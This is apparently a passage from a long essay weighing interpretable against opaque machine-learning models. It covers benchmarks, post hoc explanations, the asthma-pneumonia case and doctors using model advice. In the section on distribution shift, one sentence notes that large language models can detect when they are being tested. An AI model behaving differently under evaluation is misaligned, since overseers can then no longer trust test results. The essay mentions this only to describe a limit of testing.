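They also flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets, and the number of near-best trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on such experiments rather than tight theorems.

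The last step of the path is weak because it defines "near-best" relative to the best model in the simpler family. A large share of near-best models therefore doesn't show that any of them matches an opaque model, which the analyst has to check with held-out tests. More data also weakens the argument, because the gap between training error and error on new data shrinks as the number of examples grows, even when the labels are noisy.

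Noise shrinks the measured difference between models even when there is more data, but how much this matters depends on the kind of noise. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on chance events, such as finding a job. If such events cause the noise, the better model in the example is only 3 points better at predicting what will happen. If the noise comes from clerks mistyping diagnoses, the better model is still 5 points better at identifying who is ill, but the wrong labels make the difference look smaller.

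In 2025 Rudin limited her claim by distinguishing noisy problems from problems without noise. The outcome of a noisy problem, such as predicting rearrest or manhole fires, is partly random even when the inputs are known, whereas the inputs fully determine the outcome of a problem without noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph. She classes vision and language as problems without noise, and accepts that complex neural networks dominate them and that large Rashomon sets may be less common there. She writes that neural networks have not made noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't".

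This is a much better claim than a general denial of the trade-off, but noise alone can't explain where networks do better. Predicting the next word of a text is a noisy problem by her definition, because many words can follow the same sentence, yet networks are far better at it than any model a person can read. The amount of data and the structure of the inputs must matter too. Noise also depends on what people record. Ten entries in a medical file may leave a diagnosis uncertain when a scan would settle it. If only an opaque model can use the scan, the trade-off remains even though a simple model does equally well with the ten entries.

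### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

Developers who want to keep an accurate opaque model often add a post hoc explanation. For images, this is commonly a saliency map, which highlights the parts that most influenced the output. Other methods fit a simple model to the opaque model's outputs, either in general or only for inputs similar to the one being explained.

Rudin's objection that an imitation must be wrong somewhere applies even to close imitations. If an explanation agrees with the original model in 90% of cases, a user can't tell whether the case at hand is among the other 10%. She also warns that an imitation may rely on race when the original doesn't, which may have happened when the news organization ProPublica investigated COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But COMPAS seems to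 be nonlinear, and it may not use race directly. The scores could still have unfair effects, but people can check for those in the outcomes without explaining the model.

A saliency map can be true but uninformative. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A map shows which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

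In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues object that post hoc explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the model works. They also complain that the explanations can change greatly after a tiny change in the input. A one-variable model shows how this happens:

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The output of the model f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) is never more than 0.01 away from x, but its slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), ranges from −9 to 11. An explanation based on slope would be that raising x strongly raises the output at x = 0 and strongly lowers it at x = 0.00314. Both explanations are faithful to the model at those points, but a user would do better with the unfaithful summary that the output is about x.

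That gives some support to the reply by Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's calculation. They argue that people rely on explanations from human experts, which often don't match the process behind the experts' judgments. Scientists also learn from idealized models that are literally false, a point they take from the philosopher Andrés Páez.

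They also cite experiments. In one, by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with help from an opaque model. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw saliency maps, because they were more likely to follow the model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In another, by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

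Hatherley and colleagues also report experiments with results less favorable to explanations. Adebayo and colleagues obtained reassuring explanations even for untrained models. Jesus and colleagues found that people sometimes made worse decisions with explanations than without them. Vered and colleagues found that explanations sometimes made people more inclined to accept a model's output uncritically.

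An approximate explanation can therefore help, but being approximately true doesn't guarantee that it will. The comparison with idealized models in science is also weaker than it looks, because a physicist who ignores friction usually knows when friction matters, while a doctor looking at a saliency map usually doesn't know when the map misleads. Senoner's result is good evidence because the study measured the radiologists' accuracy directly. But it supports only that combination of doctors, model and maps for that task, so using saliency maps for another task requires another experiment. It also doesn't show whether an interpretable model would have done better, because the comparison was with the same opaque model without maps.

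Babic and colleagues would accept opaque models for some medical uses. For detecting irregular heartbeats, they would use a more accurate black box without an explanation and rely on evidence that it is safe and effective. For deciding which patients get scarce dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model even if it were less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), an Error Statistics blog post about their article, presents the choice as one between explaining black boxes and testing them. On this view the trade-off is sometimes real, and post hoc explanation is a poor way around it. *Data over dialogue* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for medicine, partly because developers often don't specify what an explanation is for, even though different people need different things from one.

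### Measuring interpretability

Showing a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability requires measuring both, but only accuracy has standard measures. DARPA's own call describes measuring the effectiveness of explanations as "a research challenge in its own right". Gunning and Aha later wrote that this requires experiments on users. The measures they listed were users' satisfaction, their mental model of the system, their task performance and whether they trust the system appropriately. These measures can conflict, since an explanation that satisfies users may also mislead them.

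Even for simple models, which one is more interpretable can depend on the purpose. A balanced decision tree with 32 endpoints contains 31 conditions, but a person can classify any one case by answering five questions. A formula with ten terms is shorter to write down, but applying it takes ten multiplications. The tree is easier for a nurse with one patient, while the formula may be easier for an auditor who wants to know how age affects everybody's score. A chart with a single axis for explainability can't show this difference, because it has to rank the two models in the same order for every purpose.

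This problem affects the denial of the trade-off as much as the chart. Rudin holds that interpretability depends on the field and has no all-purpose definition. Her category covers anything from a list of three rules to a model restricted only lightly, for example by requiring its output to rise with a certain variable. In 2025 she suggested that Breiman saw a conflict because he counted only linear models and CART trees as simple, while she includes sums of one-variable curves and optimized trees. A linear model of rearrest can't represent a risk that falls with age and then levels off, but a sum of curves can. She is right that the wider category is more accurate. But if the category can keep widening, no failure to find an accurate interpretable model can count against her, because someone may not have tried the right kind yet.

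The question has a definite answer once people fix the task, the data, the training methods and a measure of simplicity. For example, a hospital can measure how much held-out accuracy it loses by allowing only models with ten rules or fewer. Rudin proposed two policies that would make organizations ask such questions before using models for important decisions. The stricter policy would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. Its weakness is that a company selling the black box has little reason to search hard for an interpretable rival, although Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to encourage some care.

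## What comparisons of interpretable and opaque models have measured

The many comparisons of interpretable and opaque models have produced results ranging from ties to clear wins for either kind. Much of this variation comes from how researchers set up the comparisons.

### Fair comparisons

Both models should face the same test cases. Suppose an opaque model classifies 900 of 1,000 cases correctly and an interpretable one 885. If each had its own random test set, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −1.2 to 4.2 percentage points, so the interpretable model might even be better. If both face the same 1,000 cases, only the cases on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference. Say the opaque model alone is right on 30 and the interpretable model alone on 15. The standard error of the difference is then

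√(30 + 15 − 15²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.67 percentage points

and the interval runs from 0.2 to 2.8 points. The same scores now show that the opaque model is probably better.

*TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark for models that predict from tables, applies this principle on a large scale. Its organizers selected 51 data sets from 1,053 candidates and ran 16 kinds of model about 25 million times. They fix every split in advance, so all methods get identical training and test cases. They also use nested cross-validation, as *Position* (2026) describes, tuning each model on one part of the data and scoring it on cases not used in the tuning.

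It is harder to guarantee that both kinds of model were tuned with equal effort. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that compared neural networks to sums of one-variable curves on 430 real data sets, and found no consistent winner. The original researchers judged the network better on 27% of the data sets and the sum of curves better on 19%. They gave no clear verdict on 46%, often because they were interested in a third model.

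Doohan and colleagues' statistical analysis of the scores found that results from the same paper were very similar. Differences between papers accounted for about three quarters of the otherwise unexplained variation on two common measures, and for 97% on a third. These differences may partly reflect the kinds of data each team studied, but they may also reflect how carefully each team tuned its models, which most papers did not describe. Where papers gave the size of the network, the median was only 21 parameters beyond the input layer, so the review provides little evidence about large networks.

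A fair comparison also needs a strong model on each side. Rudin's two best-known examples differ in this respect. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which researchers had to explain an opaque model of loan repayment. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead, and reported that its accuracy was within one percentage point of their best neural network's. In the other example, the three-rule list that CORELS found in the Florida arrest records predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. The credit example is better evidence about the trade-off because the team trained a flexible opaque model on the same data. COMPAS is a single commercial product, so matching it doesn't rule out a more accurate opaque model. Efron's warning to Breiman also applies to Rudin, since a team that hopes for a tie has little reason to tune the opaque model carefully.

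### Additive models with fitted curves

The strongest interpretable models for tables are usually additive. An additive model with k inputs computes

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_k(x_k)

where each g is a curve that a person can plot and read. Linear regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line, and this restriction can be costly. Suppose that equal numbers of patients arrive with temperatures of 35, 37 and 39 degrees, and that 12%, 3% and 12% of them die. The best straight line through these rates is flat, so a linear model predicts 9% for everyone and learns nothing from temperature. A curve can fit all three rates exactly.

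An explainable boosting machine builds its curves from many small decision trees, each using only one input. In the example, it starts by predicting 9% for everyone, which is off by +3, −6 and +3 points. A tree that uses only temperature is fitted to these errors, and the machine adds a small fraction of the tree's output to its predictions. If the fraction is a tenth, the predictions move to 9.3%, 8.4% and 9.3%. The next tree uses only age and is fitted to the remaining errors. The machine cycles through all the inputs in this way many times, then adds up the temperature trees to get one temperature curve and does the same for every other input.

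For yes/no outcomes, the curves add up to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". If the starting value is −2.0 and a patient's temperature adds 0.8 and age 0.5, the total is −0.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 33%. The patient's doctor can see how much each input contributed. Greenwell points out in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package* that these explanations are exact, unlike most post hoc ones.

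The machine can also include terms for chosen pairs of inputs, and people read each of these terms as a colored grid. A pair term can represent the earlier case of two drugs that are harmful only together. But 20 inputs make 190 possible pairs, so a model with many pair terms takes much longer to read.

Pair terms also affect comparisons between models. A rival additive method builds its curves from small neural networks, and its developers found that it could outperform explainable boosting machines. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that the boosting machines were often more accurate, and attributes the disagreement to the earlier study's settings, which allowed the boosting machines no pair terms.

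### Differences among interpretable models

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets, nine for predicting numbers and seven for predicting yes/no outcomes. For numbers, explainable boosting machines ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came next, along with another additive method and polynomial regression. Linear regression and ordinary decision trees were in the lowest group. For yes/no outcomes, explainable boosting machines led slightly, and most other methods were hard to tell apart.

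The more flexible methods took ten to a hundred times as long to train as the simple ones. A method that searches for the best small decision tree took about a hundred times as long as the standard method. Its trees were much smaller but, if anything, slightly less accurate. This result doesn't fit well with Rudin's suggestion that better optimization would raise the grade Breiman gave trees for accuracy, although it supports her view that optimization makes trees easier to read.

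The study includes no opaque models, so it can't measure the gap between them and interpretable ones. But it supports Rudin's point that the size of the gap depends on which interpretable model people choose for the comparison.

### The size of the gap

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 data sets. They tuned all of them extensively, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. A strict trade-off would mean that interpretability always reduces accuracy, so a few data sets on which an additive model does as well as the opaque ones are enough to refute it. Opaque models could still be somewhat more accurate on average.

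A study from September 2026 gives an average. It reports the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which measures how well a model's scores separate two groups:

AUC = probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative case

with ties counting as half. Suppose two sick people score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy people score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of a sick and a healthy person, and the sick person scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require anyone to choose a threshold for treatment.

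Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, trained four kinds of opaque model: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. They tuned each of them separately on 20 random splits of every data set. On the eight data sets with yes/no outcomes, the average results were:

| Model | AUC | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
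| Opaque models, average of four kinds | 0.917 | 0.913–0.921 |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 0.900 | 0.896–0.904 |
| Linear model | 0.883 | 0.880–0.887 |

Replacing straight lines with curves closed half of the gap between the linear model and the opaque ones. The intervals don't overlap, but they cover only the variation between random splits. The comparison used just eight data sets, so the average gap could easily be larger or smaller on a different collection. It also leaves out the best model of each kind. Picking the best opaque model for each data set would probably raise the 0.917, and adding pair terms might raise the 0.900.

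The gap can sound trivial or substantial depending on how people describe it. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. In the table, the additive model achieves 96% of the opaque models' improvement over guessing (0.400/0.417), and the linear model achieves 92%. But the additive model puts 10.0% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8.3% for the opaque models, which is a fifth more errors.

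Selbæk and Hammer designed their study to evaluate post hoc explanations such as SHAP, a popular method that divides each prediction of an opaque model among the inputs. They turned these contributions into one curve per input and made predictions by adding up the curves. These predictions had an AUC of 0.895, about the same as those of the additive model they had fitted directly. They attribute the opaque models' remaining advantage to interactions between inputs, which one-variable curves can't show. A hospital that explains an opaque model with such curves therefore keeps the extra accuracy, but the curves leave out the part of the model that produces it.

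### What one or two points mean for 10,000 people

If two models differ by one percentage point in accuracy, the less accurate one makes 100 more wrong decisions for every 10,000 people.

A difference in AUC needs a threshold before anyone can translate it into decisions. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 people are ill and that the clinic can tolerate false alarms for 10% of the healthy, or 900 people. If the scores of the ill and the healthy follow bell curves of equal width, the share of ill people that a model finds is

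Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.28)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and 1.28 is the point that 10% of it exceeds. An AUC of 0.917 gives 75% and an AUC of 0.900 gives 70%. The opaque model finds about 750 of the ill people and the additive model about 700, so a gap of 1.7 points in AUC means that about 50 more people go undetected.

Models with similar overall accuracy can also differ in ways that matter for a particular use. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It’s Just Not That Simple*, trained models to identify expensive houses in King County, Washington, so that tax assessors could decide which ones to inspect. The best opaque model, a set of boosted trees, was less than one percentage point more accurate overall than the best interpretable one. But the assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. Among the quarter that each model ranked highest, 85%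 of the opaque model's choices were expensive, compared with 78% for the best interpretable model.

They also predicted which Portuguese students would fail, so that schools could offer tutoring to a quarter of the students. The best opaque model and a logistic regression both scored 77% on the same measure. The interpretable models in both problems were linear models and decision trees, so an additive model with curves might have narrowed the gap for houses.

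### Pretrained models for tables

The opaque models in these comparisons learn each table from scratch. Some newer models, such as TabPFN from the company Prior Labs, are large neural networks already trained on artificial tables. Users supply the labeled rows of a real table together with the new cases, and the network returns predictions without changing its parameters. This may help most with small tables, where a flexible model that starts from scratch has the least data to learn from.

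In 2025, *TabArena* found that the best neural networks and pretrained models roughly matched or outperformed boosted trees, long the standard choice for tables. Pretrained models have since taken a clear lead. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its strongest version, released that September, ranks first of 89 methods on the TabArena benchmark. It beat the best conventional model, a tuned neural network, in 96% of comparisons. Every method in the top ten is either a pretrained model or an automated system that tunes and combines many models.

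*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists explainable boosting machines among the methods that the benchmark tests on the same splits, so they rank below the top ten. Pretrained models have almost certainly widened the accuracy gap between the best opaque and the best additive models, but the rankings don't show by how much. A model can win 96% of comparisons by an AUC margin of 0.001 or of 0.05, and only the larger margin would matter to many patients or borrowers.

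These results count against Rudin's 2025 remark that neural networks can't make noticeable progress on many noisy problems, at least as a general rule about tabular data. The remark could still be true of particular problems, such as predicting rearrest, where the best possible model may be only slightly better than a short list of rules.

The lead is smaller when the new cases differ from the training data. A second benchmark includes tests on cases from a later period or from a different group, such as another hospital. Conventional neural networks that are heavily tuned and combined still do best on these tests and on very large tables. However, Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5 matches the best rivals on these tests when tables have at most 100,000 rows. These results give little support to interpretable models, since the networks that do better are opaque too.

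### Whether people understand interpretable models better

Anyone who gives up accuracy for interpretability expects people to understand the model better. Bell and colleagues tested this with 168 people who worked in education and 168 in real estate. Each person saw one opaque and one interpretable model for a problem in their own field. Every model came with a list of the inputs that mattered most overall. People who saw a decision tree also got its diagram, those who saw a linear regression got its formula, and some people got SHAP explanations for the opaque model.

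The participants then had to predict the model's output for a particular student or house and name the model's most important input. On average, they did no better on either task with the interpretable models, and they found those models more confusing. They were worst at naming a decision tree's most important input, often choosing the one at the top of the diagram whether or not it was right. In the education study, they were best at predicting the output of an opaque model with no explanation.

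This result counts against the assumption that a model is easy to understand because it is a tree or an equation. But the whole survey took nine or ten minutes on average, so the tasks measured how well people could guess after a brief look. A person who patiently follows a tree from top to bottom always gets its output right, so many participants evidently didn't do this. An auditor with a day to spend could follow the tree for every kind of case and could also look for mistakes in it, a skill that neither task tested. The researchers also acknowledge that some people misunderstood the question about the most important input and answered for the individual case instead of the whole model.

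### Images and sound

Additive models need inputs that mean something individually, such as a patient's age. The brightness of a single pixel in a photograph has no such meaning, because moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel while the picture still shows the same bird. Similarly, starting a sound recording a hundredth of a second later changes its values throughout. A curve for each pixel or instant would be easy to plot, but people couldn't learn anything about birds or speech from it.

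Breiman's yes/no questions solved a similar problem for mass spectra. Nobody has written questions about photographs that work as well as the features that neural networks learn. Prototype networks are a compromise, in which a neural network learns the features but the last steps of the calculation are readable. Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues introduced the best-known version, ProtoPNet, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. It works as follows:

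1. An ordinary neural network turns the photograph into a grid of patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers.
2. For each species, training selects ten prototypes, which are patches from training photographs, such as the head of one particular bird.
3. The model finds the patch of the new photograph that is closest to each prototype and converts the distance d between their lists of numbers into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + 0.0001)). This is about 9.2 for an identical patch and 0.7 for one at distance 1.
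4. A weighted sum of these similarities gives a score for each species.

ProtoPNet identifies birds in photographs by matching patches of each image with prototypes. A user can see which patches matched which prototypes and how much each match added to the score. ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary opaque model with the same underlying network, and in some cases it was more accurate.

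But the lists of numbers in the first step still come from an opaque network with millions of parameters. The model may match a wing in the new photograph to a wing in a training photograph, and the birdwatcher may agree that they look alike. The match and its score don't show whether the network used the feathers' color, their pattern, or something in the image that people can't see.

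## Relying on a tested model that nobody can explain

People who want an accurate model for photographs or sound recordings usually have to accept one they can't fully understand. The best argument for accepting it is that people already rely on many things they can't explain, above all in medicine.

### Treatments without a known mechanism

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended relying on tested models that nobody can explain by comparing them to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients accept such drugs because experience and trials show that they help.

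London also thinks that explanations in medicine are often worse evidence than trials. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would keep the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because people who took the supplements developed cancer and died at higher rates than those who didn't. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail, although their developers had reasons to expect them to work.

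London concludes that a model's accuracy compared with the alternatives matters most. In the last section, a gap of 1.7 points in AUC left about 50 more sick people undetected in every 10,000. London argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless something offsets such losses.

The comparison with drugs has two weaknesses. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, while most tests of models only compare predictions with old records. A drug's composition also stays the same, but the data that a model receives can change as soon as a hospital replaces its software. London addresses both weaknesses with a much stricter standard than accuracy on held-out cases. He wants trials that compare models with standard care, continued checks after a model enters use, and a list of approved tasks for each model, like a drug's approved uses.

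People are opaque too, as Søgaard argued. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* reports an example from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks: anyone can recognize a written number, but nobody can explain how they do it.

### Computational reliabilism

In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek turned this kind of argument into a general theory called computational reliabilism. It builds on reliabilism, the older view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A person with good eyesight can know that there is a tree ahead without knowing how eyes work. Durán (2025) applies the theory to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*. On his account, people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are usually true.

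To judge whether an algorithm is reliable, people look at indicators that don't require them to follow its calculation. Durán sorts these into three types:

- technical performance, such as error rates, validation against new data and the record of similar methods
- scientific practice, such as whether experts helped to build the algorithm and whether its categories make sense in their field
- social scrutiny, such as debate, replication and further tests by other researchers

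Durán argues that high accuracy alone is not enough, citing a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to recognize criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs and reported an AUC of 0.954. As a check, they retrained the network on random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve. Durán thinks the result still gives nobody a reason to believe that a person is a criminal. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to anything researchers know about crime.

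Social scrutiny matters in his other main example. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used a system from the company BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might help, and it picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib. Other scientists warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defenses against viruses. The debate and further laboratory tests helped establish for which patients the suggestion was sound.

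Durán compares algorithms to microscopes, which people trust because of the laws of optics, careful calibration and a community that can check what others report seeing. The comparison only partly supports his case, because the laws of optics explain how a microscope works. Nobody has comparable laws for a trained network, so trust in it has to depend more on the other indicators. Durán acknowledges that he has no general way to rank the indicators or to settle conflicts between them.

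A more serious difficulty is that the same algorithm can be reliable for one set of cases and unreliable for another. Hatherley (2025) points out in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that people could compare a model with a doctor across the whole population, in one town, or among patients with a particular disease. The model may do better in one comparison and the doctor in another, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the others.

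### The surgeon with a 90% cure rate

Hinton put the case for opaque models more bluntly on Twitter on February 20, 2020. He asked people to imagine that they have cancer and must choose between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and a black-box AI surgeon that cures 90%, and then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. If 100 patients chose the AI, on average ten more of them would be cured than with the human surgeon, so a law against that choice would need a very good justification.

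Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, replied that we should talk about the other 10%. The AI might have learned mostly from white men and do worse for women and Black patients. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, an essay on medical evidence, develops her point. Suppose the AI cures 94% of a group that makes up four fifths of patients and 74% of everyone else. Its average is still 90%:

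0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 74% = 90%

If the human surgeon cures 80% of both groups, patients in the smaller group should choose the human.

The best policy in the essay's example also depends on whether the AI and the human surgeon fail with the same patients. If the human would have failed with every patient the AI fails with, no policy cures more patients than sending everyone to the AI. But if their failures are independent, only 2% of patients (10% of 20%) can't be cured by either, so a hospital that could match every patient to the right surgeon would cure 98%. The human cure rate is also an average over many teams, some of which may already do better than 90%.

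A hospital can test a model without knowing how it works, by recording which patients were cured and comparing groups of patients. But it can't compare every possible group. Ten yes/no characteristics define 1,024 groups, so a trial with 1,000 patients averages about one patient per group. Somebody has to decide which groups to examine, and knowing what the model relies on would help.

### Asthma and pneumonia

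*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case against relying on accuracy. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

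Their reason came from another model, which learned readable rules and was less accurate than the networks. One rule was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher.

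A held-out test can't detect that a model's accuracy depends on the treatment patients received. Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care and that 25% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% matches the death rate among the held-out patients with asthma, because they also got intensive care. If a hospital relies on that prediction and sends 1,000 such patients home, about 250 will die instead of 50. Changing the prediction to 25% would prevent this but worsen the model's test score. Using the model this way causes a distribution shift, because it changes the treatment patients get.

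The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the patients who had asthma. But they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home.

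Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted additive models, with and without terms for pairs of inputs, to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. They also tried to predict which patients at a large hospital would be readmitted within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs and almost 200,000 training cases.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
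| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosting | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pair terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The table doesn't include a neural network. The networks of the 1990s had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these pneumonia records, which would put them at about 0.86, level with the additive model. So in this case, using a readable model sacrificed little or no accuracy.

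The additive model contained the asthma pattern too, and anyone could see it in the graph. The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too got care earlier or more intensively. Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. According to the American Association for the Advancement of Science's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the network had probably learned the chest pain pattern, but the old rule learner gave no warning because it had found no rules about chest pain.

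An expert can repair the additive model by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But the expert has to rely on other knowledge to choose the right value, because the records contain little information about how patients with asthma fare without intensive care. Doctors also recognized the error because they already knew that asthma is dangerous for people with pneumonia. Otherwise, they might have concluded from the graph that asthma lowers the risk.

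London uses the case to support his own view. He argues that the model was right about who dies under the usual care, which is what its data could show, and that the mistake would be to use it to predict who would die without that care. Caruana partly agrees. In the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), he says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. Durán makes a similar point, that doctors assumed the model was predicting risk for patients who all receive the same care.

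London proposes validating a model for the exact decision that people will make with it. A trial in which some hospitals used the predictions to decide whom to admit could have exposed the asthma problem, but the evidence would have been patients' deaths. The researchers of the 1990s found the problem by reading a rule. This is a strong reason to fit a readable model to the same data before any trial, even if people eventually use an opaque one.

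### When the patients change

Distribution shift can also come from outside. Go back to Hinton's surgeons and suppose that a new kind of patient begins to arrive, perhaps with a type of tumor that was rare in the training data. The AI cures only 50% of these patients, while the human still cures 80%. If the new patients make up a share q of the total, the AI's overall cure rate is

0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q = 0.9 − 0.4q

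The AI loses its advantage over the human, who cures 80%, once a quarter of the patients are of the new kind (q = 0.25). When 40% are, the AI cures only 74%. No test on the original patients, however large, could have predicted this.

Hatherley gives some everyday causes of such shifts. A hospital may change its record-keeping software, or wealthier people with different diseases may move into its district. When a celebrity announces a rare illness, many more people come in to ask about it, and a model trained on earlier patients may handle them badly.

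Defenders of opaque models can reply that monitoring would catch the change. Suppose the hospital reviews every 100 operations by the AI and raises an alarm if 16 or more fail. While the cure rate is 90%, about 4% of reviews raise a false alarm. Once the rate has dropped to 80%, about 87% of reviews raise the alarm. The hospital needs far fewer cases if it counts the new patients separately. If it raises an alarm at five or more failures among 20 of these patients, the chance of a false alarm is again about 4%, and a cure rate of 50% triggers the alarm more than 99% of the time.

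Once the hospital recognizes the problem, it can send the new kind of patient to the human surgeon and keep using the AI for everyone else. If a quarter of patients are of the new kind, this cures 87.5% of all patients, more than the AI or the human surgeon could cure alone.

This is a good reply when results arrive quickly and someone can tell which patients to count separately. A clinic can soon find out whether a model has misread an X-ray that a specialist also examines. But doctors may need years to know whether they have cured a cancer, and the model would stay in use in the meantime. A trial also has to show how a model will behave in normal use, which is hard to guarantee for large language models that can detect that they are being tested.

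Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, report that researchers disagree about whether an explanation would help to catch the failure sooner. Some use explanations to find out whether a model relies on something that won't hold elsewhere. Others think explanations are only a sanity check, and that it is more efficient to clean the data or to use a separate method that flags unusual cases. Interpretable models can fail too, and Hoadley's company had to rebuild some of its readable scorecards every two years or so. But people can inspect interpretable models for parts likely to fail, as with the asthma term.

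### Doctors who have to weigh the advice

In Hinton's example the AI operates by itself, but most medical models only advise a doctor, who may ignore them. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue that London overlooks this. Patients' outcomes depend on how well the doctor and the model do together. They suggest that putting accuracy first can itself be a lethal prejudice, because a more accurate model doesn't always lead to better decisions.

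A doctor who uses an opaque model can do worse than the model alone if the doctor can't tell when it is right. Suppose that a doctor has to choose between two treatments and is right in 80% of cases, that the model is right in 90%, and that their errors are independent. They are both right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 2%. They disagree in the other 26%, made up of 18% where the model is right and 8% where the doctor is. A doctor who always follows the model is right in 90% of cases. One who can't tell who is right, and follows the model in half of the disagreements at random, is right in 72% + 13% = 85%.

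If a readable model that is right in 88% of cases replaces the opaque one, the doctor and the model are both right in 70.4% of cases and disagree in 27.2%. If the model's reasons help the doctor settle three quarters of the disagreements correctly, the doctor is right in 70.4 + 20.4 = 90.8% of cases. That is higher than the doctor's accuracy when always following the opaque model, even though the opaque model is more accurate than the readable one.

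The result depends on the figure of three quarters, and there isn't much evidence for a figure that high. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is most common among experts, after people have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when they find the algorithm opaque. The research supports the first half of the argument, that doctors may waste the accuracy of an opaque model, but it doesn't show that they would use a readable model well. In the experiment by Bell and colleagues, people found readable models more confusing, though they had only a few minutes with them. Hatherley and colleagues also report that members of two citizens' juries valued interpretability less in health care than elsewhere, so patients may agree with London.

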